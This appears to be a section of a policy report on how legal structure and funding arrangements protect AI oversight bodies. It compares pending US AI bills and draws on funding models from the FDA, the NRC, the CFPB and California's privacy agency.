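In July 2010 the new coalition government proposed to abolish the authority and divide its work between the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, and a new research regulator. Ministers could not make this change on their own, because an act of Parliament had given the authority its duties. In 2011 they gained a general power to reorganize public bodies, but it required them to consult the public and then return to Parliament for approval.

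The delay helped the authority's defenders. Two parliamentary committees doubted that the Care Quality Commission, which was struggling with its existing work, could take on more. Most respondents to the 2012 consultation opposed the transfer, and the government dropped the plan in January 2013. An independent review later that year also recommended keeping the authority separate, but said the authority should cut costs.

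The people it regulated had their own reason to keep it, because embryo research was controversial and a license from a respected specialist body helped scientists show that their work was lawful and under control. This fits Greasley and Hanretty's finding that regulators meant to reassure the public tend to last longer than other bodies.

A statute could have given Parliament similar time to examine Prime Minister Burnham's transfer of the UK AI institute in 2026, though it might not have prevented the move.

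### Do weak powers protect a body?

A body with weak powers makes fewer enemies. The health research agency, for example, was safer without its guidelines. But the Office of Technology Assessment had no power over anyone, and Congress still closed it.

Whether other people's work depends on the body seems to matter more, judging from the two that survived. Fertility clinics cannot operate without a license, so a government that closes the licensing authority has to find someone else to issue licenses. The Transportation Safety Board has weak powers, but the law assigns it accidents to investigate and requires the Transportation Department to respond to its recommendations.

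Legally required duties have made bodies harder to remove in a few cases, but they don't guarantee survival. The Chemical Safety Board has such duties, and the White House has still tried to close it six times. The duties did give the board's defenders something specific to point to after each accident.

### The AI bills compared

Several proposals in Congress would give the US AI institute or a new office statutory duties, regulatory power, or both. The main difference between them is whether developers would need anything from that body.

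The most modest proposal is the U.S. House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would write the institute into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep testing voluntary.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have given the institute 27 duties. It took its provisions on the institute from the Young-Cantwell bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But the House bill added the regulatory job of licensing "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would check developers' safety plans.

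The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) kept the private verifiers and replaced the institute with a new under secretary of commerce. The other two proposals are Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft. A dash in the table marks an unclear point.

| Bill | How the office is established | Who appoints its head | Required tasks | Access to models | Power to block | Duty to publish | Hiring authority |
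|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Science bill | Center inside NIST within 60 days; ends after 5 years | Commerce secretary | Test US and foreign models; support voluntary standards | By agreement | None | Guidance only; test results optional | Up to 15 experts at special pay |
| Great American AI Act draft | Center within 60 days; ends after 3 years | Commerce secretary | Test models; license private verifiers | Voluntary, plus verifiers' reports | None of its own; attorneys general can go to court | Periodic summaries of audit findings | Experts at special pay, no limit on number |
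| FRONTIER Act, July | One line of definitions | Commerce secretary | Write rules; license verifiers; receive incident reports | Verifiers can see records of the largest developers at any time | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Public register; developers publish their own reports | None |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Regulator in the Commerce Department | — | Evaluations, without binding safety standards | — | Yes | — | — |
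| MONITOR Act | Regulator in the Commerce Department | — | Evaluations and approval before release | — | Yes | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Regulator in the Commerce Department | — | Evaluations and oversight of safety plans | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, in an emergency | — | — |

The special pay could be as high as the vice president's salary, well above the normal federal scale. That would help the office compete with AI companies for testers.

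### What the House Science bill would have prevented

If the House Science bill had been law since 2025, a commerce secretary could not have closed the US institute or formally moved it out of NIST just by announcing it. The bill would also have given the director a place in any White House process on AI policy, a clause the director could have cited in June 2026, when the president assigned the design of classified tests to other agencies.

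But the bill would not have kept Collin Burns in his job. It has no fixed term for the director and no limit on the reasons for dismissal, so a secretary could remove one director after another. It also would not have stopped the White House from pausing most of the institute's public reports, because under the bill the director "may" publish evaluations but does not have to. Changing "may" to "shall", with an exception for dangerous details, would protect public access to the results better than a fixed term would.

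The House Science bill would also prevent information that a company gives the institute from becoming public without the company's consent, and bar federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate the related activity. These limits make companies more willing to cooperate, but they could also stop testers from giving evidence of a serious flaw to a regulator that could order a repair.

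An expiry date further weakens the protection a statute gives. Opponents normally have to pass a new law to abolish a statutory body. If the original law expires, supporters have to pass a new one to keep the body, and opponents only have to block it. The draft Great American AI Act would have expired after three years, when some of its verifiers might have barely started work.

Sponsors probably accept such limits because, as Moe argued, a smaller mandate is easier to pass. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reported that the House Science Committee approved its bill unanimously in June 2026. Representative Obernolte, the sponsor, proposed removing the limit of 15 special experts and authorizing more money, but withdrew both amendments. The chairman, Brian Babin, wanted to avoid anything that might "undermine future progress on the bill".

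### An office created in one line

The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 gave its new under secretary far more responsibility. Within 180 days, this official would have to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model is substantial. But the only sentence that created the post was in the list of definitions. It described an under secretary of commerce for AI security "who shall be appointed by the Secretary".

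Critics objected that the bill had no section establishing the office, authorized no money for it and gave it no special hiring authority. The June draft had provided all three for the institute. A commerce secretary who disliked the law could appoint nobody, or appoint someone but provide no staff. Nobody would then license the verifiers, and the largest developers could not meet their duty to hire a licensed verifier.

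The method of appointment was also unusual, since the president normally nominates under secretaries of commerce and the Senate confirms them. It was probably lawful, because the Constitution lets Congress give department heads the power to appoint lower-ranking officers. It would be quicker, but senators would lose their chance to question the person who would write most of the rules.

The July text also limited the under secretary's power to decide which models the law covered. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the under secretary could raise that threshold but never lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the office would have to go back to Congress to bring those models under the law.

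The revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. But the commerce secretary could still stall the law by doing nothing, unless the bill also required the secretary to open the office by a certain date, provided for an acting head if the post is empty, and let the office hire experts quickly.

### Who could stop a model?

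The July FRONTIER text included a power to block models, but gave it to the commerce secretary rather than the under secretary. The secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer was using it only internally, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

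These limits protect companies from arbitrary orders, and they may also protect the office, because a developer that can challenge an order has less reason to attack the body that issued it. The summary also describes the section as the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. That would probably have ruled out using export controls to make Anthropic's models unavailable in June 2026, if catastrophic risk was the reason.

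Under the earlier Great American AI Act draft, a verifier could report a product it thought too dangerous to release, and a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The article also defended the use of private verifiers and argued that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe, and that the science has to develop fast.

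The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questioned the need for a private industry of assessors. It suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. It also warned that a legal requirement to pass a test is only as effective as the testing agency's ability to keep up with new models.

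The institute's warning applies to every bill that would let the government block a model. An agency with too few testers would have to delay safe products or approve models it had hardly examined. Delays would anger developers, and a hasty approval could discredit the agency if the model then caused harm. Private verifiers could share the workload, but the agency would still need enough experts to judge the verifiers.

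### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these bills had become law by early December. The table also lists several proposals that would put other departments in charge or were still under negotiation.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House Science) | Committee approved it unanimously in June; no House vote by mid-September |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Young, Cantwell) | Reintroduced in the Senate in February |
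| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June; its sponsors turned the core into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 23 and sent to two House committees; Trahan has since revised it |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Outline released November 19; still a discussion draft |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
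| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Announced in July |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Reported in September |

By September 17, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House Science bill had therefore stalled despite its unanimous committee vote.

The FRONTIER Act began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It went to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee session in September and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

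The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put the Energy Department in charge of testing and require, within 360 days, a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, possibly including a new agency, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, which is probably this one.

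The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, and require companies to build the technical means to do so (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The Senate negotiators' draft would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care, a legal requirement to take reasonable precautions (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

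In September, Schiff called putting independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas (Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service listed on December 3, goes further and would require approval before an advanced model is released. Of all the proposals, it would make developers most dependent on the new regulator, so they would probably resist it most.

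The SAFE AI Act would combine civil penalties with an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Its sponsors were still seeking comments on the text from experts and the relevant committees, and could therefore add the clauses on appointments, publication and hiring that the July FRONTIER Act lacked. Transformer reported that most of the measures would start only after 18 months. This delay would give a regulator time to recruit but leave developers without binding rules until then.

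Any bill that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Government will then be divided, and Lewis found that Congress is more likely to insulate new agencies from the president's control in that situation. But limiting his control also gives the president more reason to veto the bill.

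## Which funding arrangements protect an oversight body?

A law can require an institute to test AI models without providing the money to do it. The Chemical Safety Board, for example, received no money until seven years after its statute was passed. Legislators have tried three alternatives to the annual spending bill: charging the industry, letting a body draw on another source of public money, and guaranteeing a sum in law.

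| Arrangement | Main example | Source of the money | Who can stop or cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The US AI institute | Taxes, through a new spending law each year | Congress, by leaving it out; the administration, by spending slowly |
| Industry fees | Food and Drug Administration, Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Companies that need an approval or a license | Congress, through spending bills and fee laws |
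| Money from outside the annual budget | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | The Federal Reserve, the US central bank | The bureau's director, by not asking; Congress, by changing the law |
| Formula in law | California Privacy Protection Agency | State taxes, with a guaranteed minimum | California's voters |

### Annual appropriation: the US institute

The US institute received $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 through 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Prices and salaries rose over those years, so the same sum paid for less testing.

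Congress's instructions for fiscal 2026 gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research but only "up to" $10 million for the institute, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The same law requires agencies to get the appropriations committees' approval before they cut a listed program or move its money elsewhere. That makes it difficult to openly cut or divert the institute's budget, but leaving vacancies unfilled could weaken the institute almost as much.

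Funding can also be held up after Congress passes a spending bill. NIST has to draft a spending plan, which the Commerce Department and the White House budget office review before it goes back to Congress for approval.

Several people have proposed larger sums.

| Proposal | Amount for the institute | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Congress has not adopted it |
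| House appropriations bill for fiscal 2027 | Up to $15 million, including a grant program | Approved in committee |
| House Science bill | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | Authorization only; no House vote by mid-September |
| Amendment to the House Science bill | $100 million a year | Its sponsor withdrew it |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029 | Authorization only; discussion draft |

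The president's request is surprising because his administration had criticized the institute's original purpose and wanted to cut the rest of NIST. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the cut at 53.8 percent. About two-thirds of it came from removing one-time projects that Congress had added the year before, so NIST's regular work would have lost much less funding.

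The request also included $5 million for "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models". Two months later, administration officials told the institute to pause its public reports. Funding for a publication doesn't guarantee that the White House will release it.

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed a smaller increase, to $15 million, and would require NIST to spend part of that total on research grants for securing AI chips and verifying their location. If those grants cost $5 million, the institute's testers would have the same budget as before. The committee also kept the words "up to" for the institute's funding, although it promised NIST's quantum research "not less than" its 2026 funding. Using "not less than" for the institute as well would set a minimum at no cost.

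The Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft on November 12. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST. Its short summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for the agency but no separate figure for the institute. The House bill gives NIST about $1.3 billion. The two chambers had not agreed on final amounts by early December, as Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* noted, so the institute was presumably still spending at about its 2026 rate under the stopgap law.

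The larger figures are only authorizations. Roll Call reported that Representative Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but admitted that nobody could yet know the right amount. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes the draft that would have authorized $100 million.

The institute's problem with annual appropriations so far has been neglect more than opposition. Hardly anyone in this debate has argued for keeping its funding at $10 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte in July that the institute needed more money because its testers could easily earn more in the private sector. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have voted for the $100 million. In April, 26 organizations signed a letter from Americans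 for Responsible Innovation (2026) asking House appropriators for an increase. The signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and several AI safety groups, but none of the leading frontier developers.

### How much more does Britain spend?

In a statement collected by the Office of Senator Young, a software trade association said in February 2026 that the British institute had ten times the staff and funding of the American one. In a November report published by ABC News, the Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

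The two funding ratios probably differ only because the news agency rounded down and the trade association, which wanted Congress to spend more, rounded up. The British institute reports a budget of £66 million a year. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $86 million, or 8.6 times the American institute's $10 million.

The claim about staff is harder to check because the association gave no numbers. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff, so if that is ten times the American figure, the American institute has only about a dozen. The association may have counted all employees or applied the funding ratio to staff.

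American testers can also draw on the rest of NIST's AI research, which narrows the gap a little in practice. But most of that research has other purposes, and it would not replace a team that tests frontier models.

Britain's institute has a larger budget but no stronger legal protection. Ministers allocate its money within their department's budget, and Parliament almost never rejects a government's spending plans. A prime minister who lost interest could cut the institute's funding more easily than a US president could cut the American institute's.

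### Drug companies pay for faster reviews

Before 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) paid for new drug reviews with tax money, and drug companies complained of long waits. The companies had opposed earlier proposals for fees, partly because Congress could have cut the agency's budget by the same amount. They accepted the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 because it reserved the fees for drug reviews. In return, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines.

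In fiscal 2026, companies paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data, and they also pay annual fees on their approved drugs. These fees cover about two-thirds of the cost of the prescription drug review program.

The General Accounting Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) reports that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The money probably mattered more than its source. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues' *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003) found that additional staff shortened reviews whether fees or taxes paid for them, so Congress could have bought much of the same speed with an ordinary appropriation.

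In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. The researchers corrected their figures and stood by the main finding, and a follow-up study in 2012 found a similar pattern. This suggests that reviewers rushed some decisions to meet deadlines, but it does not show that companies could buy an approval.

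Fees also shaped which work the FDA could afford. For the first ten years, the law did not let the agency spend them on monitoring drugs after approval, work that was less immediately useful to a company waiting to sell a new product. To collect the fees, the agency also had to maintain its own spending on drug reviews. The General Accounting Office found that the FDA had reduced staff in other areas as a result.

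Congress has to renew the FDA's industry fees every five years, after the agency negotiates the terms with the industry. This gives companies a regular chance to influence their regulator's priorities. They also have a strong reason to defend its budget, because without the fees the agency would lose many of the people who review their products. Congress has renewed the fees six times, though in 2022 it did so on the last day before they expired. The next deadline is September 30, 2027.

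The fees have not made the FDA independent of the annual budget. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, it could keep working with fees it had already collected, but it could not accept new applications that required a fee. Earlier that year the health department laid off about 3,500 FDA employees. The department said it had spared drug reviewers, so the fees may have protected the jobs that mattered most to the companies paying them.

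### Nuclear plants pay for their own regulator

In 1990 Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all its budget from the companies it licenses. They pay an annual fee of more than $5 million for each operating power reactor, and applicants pay by the hour for staff time.

These fees came without the FDA's strict deadlines and did little to speed up reviews. Southern Company waited almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, for a license to build two reactors in Georgia. Difficult safety questions took up some of that time, but hourly billing also gives the regulator little financial reason to finish. Under a 2024 law, the commission cut the rate for developers of advanced reactors from $318 to $148 an hour.

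Fee funding can also become less secure when payers leave. Thirteen US nuclear reactors closed between 2013 and 2022, mostly for economic reasons, and the remaining plants had to share the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fixed costs. In 2019 Congress capped the annual fee per reactor. The cap protects the remaining plants from ever-larger bills, but it could leave the commission short of money if many more reactors close.

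Industry funding did not prevent political pressure either, because Congress still decides how much the commission may spend. Senator Pete Domenici wrote in his memoir *A Brighter Tomorrow* (2004) that he threatened in 1998 to cut the commission's budget by a third unless it changed its approach to regulation. Such a cut would have saved taxpayers almost nothing, because nuclear companies were funding the commission. Industry fees also did not stop President Trump from dismissing one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

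### Money from the Federal Reserve

Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from annual budget fights when it created the bureau in 2010. The director asks the Federal Reserve for the money the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer it, up to a legal limit. That limit was originally 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

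A trade group for payday lenders argued that funding the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve violated the constitutional rule that only Congress can appropriate money. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the argument 7 to 2. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and what the government may spend it on, so it does not have to expire every year.

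The victory protected the bureau from its opponents in court, but its own director could still decline funding without a vote in Congress. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it already held about $712 million. Mick Mulvaney, an acting director in Trump's first term, had made a similar request in 2018.

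That July, Congress cut the limit from 12 percent to 6.5 percent in a budget law that Republicans could pass with a simple majority in the Senate. Ordinary spending bills usually need 60 votes there, so taking the bureau out of the annual process had exposed it to a cut that the minority party could not block.

Another dispute was over the word "earnings". The law requires the money to come from the Federal Reserve's combined earnings, but since 2022 the Fed had been paying out more in interest than it received. In November 2025 the Justice Department concluded that the bureau therefore had no earnings to draw on. Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected that reading in December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million. Congress could have prevented this dispute by writing "revenue" in the law instead of "earnings".

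For an AI institute, the choice of director would matter at least as much as the source of the money. Outside funding gives a committed director more freedom from Congress, but a hostile director can decline to request it. A safer law would transfer the money automatically and require the director to spend it on listed duties.

### A guaranteed sum in California

California's voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in November 2020 by approving Proposition 24. The measure gave the agency $5 million for its first fiscal year and $10 million a year after that, adjusted for the cost of living. Legislators may amend the measure only in ways that further its purpose, so cutting the guaranteed sum would probably require another public vote.

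The agency has therefore avoided the Chemical Safety Board's fate, but it finished its first rules late despite steady funding. The law set a deadline of July 2022, when the agency had been recruiting for less than a year, and it completed the rules in March 2023.

The agency has since become an active enforcer. In September 2025 the retailer Tractor Supply agreed to pay $1.35 million for violations of California's privacy law. The agency also adds to the sum voters guaranteed by collecting registration fees from data brokers, companies that trade in personal information.

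The guarantee covers only a minimum of $10 million, a small sum for overseeing privacy in a state of nearly 40 million people, and the agency still depends on legislators for anything more. A federal privacy law could also take away much of the agency's work, though not its funding, by overriding many of the rules it enforces.

The United States has no national ballot measures, so an AI institute could not get quite the same protection. Congress could write a permanent yearly sum into law, which opponents could remove only by passing a new law. But a party that controls both chambers and the presidency can sometimes do that without minority votes, as the cut to the consumer bureau shows.

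### What if AI developers paid for the institute?

Drug companies pay because they need the FDA's approval. An AI developer needs nothing from the US institute, so Congress would have to create the duty to pay. Here is an invented example:

If five frontier developers each paid $20 million a year, they would raise $100 million annually. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the charge would be 0.04 percent of revenue.

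The total would match the sum Obernolte proposed and multiply the institute's 2026 budget by ten. The charge would be 0.04 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 4 percent for one with $500 million. A fairer law would divide the total among companies according to revenue.

Suppose the institute finds a serious flaw in a model and the developer objects. If the developer can stop paying, the institute could lose a fifth of its budget, enough to employ 80 testers at $250,000 a year each, including overheads. The institute's leaders would know this before they published the finding. If the developer instead leaves the market, the other four developers must pay $25 million each or the institute must manage with $80 million.

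Bank regulation before the 2008 financial crisis shows the risk of this kind of dependence. Banks paid fees to their main federal supervisor and could change supervisors by changing their type of charter. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide left the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for the smaller Office of Thrift Supervision. *The Washington Post* reported the next year that the thrift office had presented itself as the less antagonistic regulator.

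The same office supervised Washington Mutual, whose fees made up 12 to 15 percent of the office's revenue. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a Senate subcommittee report, the office's examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank in five years but did not make the bank correct them. The bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office in 2010. The fees may not have caused the leniency, since the office generally believed in leaving decisions to banks' managers. But an AI institute funded equally by five payers would depend even more on each of them.

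If developers paid their fees into a common fund, and the institute chose which models to test regardless of who had paid what, no company could treat the testers as its contractors. A developer could still withdraw, so the fund would also need a reserve, perhaps equal to a year's fees.

The law should also fix the payment schedule for several years, with a formula that neither the institute nor any single company can renegotiate. The FDA's renewals are safer than private bargaining because Congress has to approve them. An AI fee law could go further and keep the money separate from promises about how quickly the institute will test. Otherwise developers might ask for a guaranteed two-week test before every launch, even though the British institute has found that expert red-teaming alone can take several weeks.

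Finally, a company should owe the same amount whatever the testers find. The FDA already works this way, since an applicant pays when it submits a drug and gets no refund if the agency rejects it. An AI company should have to pay if it sells a frontier model in the United States, whether or not it submits the model for testing. If only companies that volunteered for testing had to pay, a developer could save $20 million a year by refusing.

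An angry developer could still withhold its next model under any of these rules, because testing would remain voluntary, so the fee would work best alongside a legal right of access. Congress would also have to let the institute spend the fees, and might use them as an excuse to cut the existing $10 million. The drug fee law's minimum for public spending would be worth copying, but it would need to cover more of the institute's work. Otherwise, the institute might have to meet the minimum by cutting work that no fee pays for, such as testing open-weight models from China.
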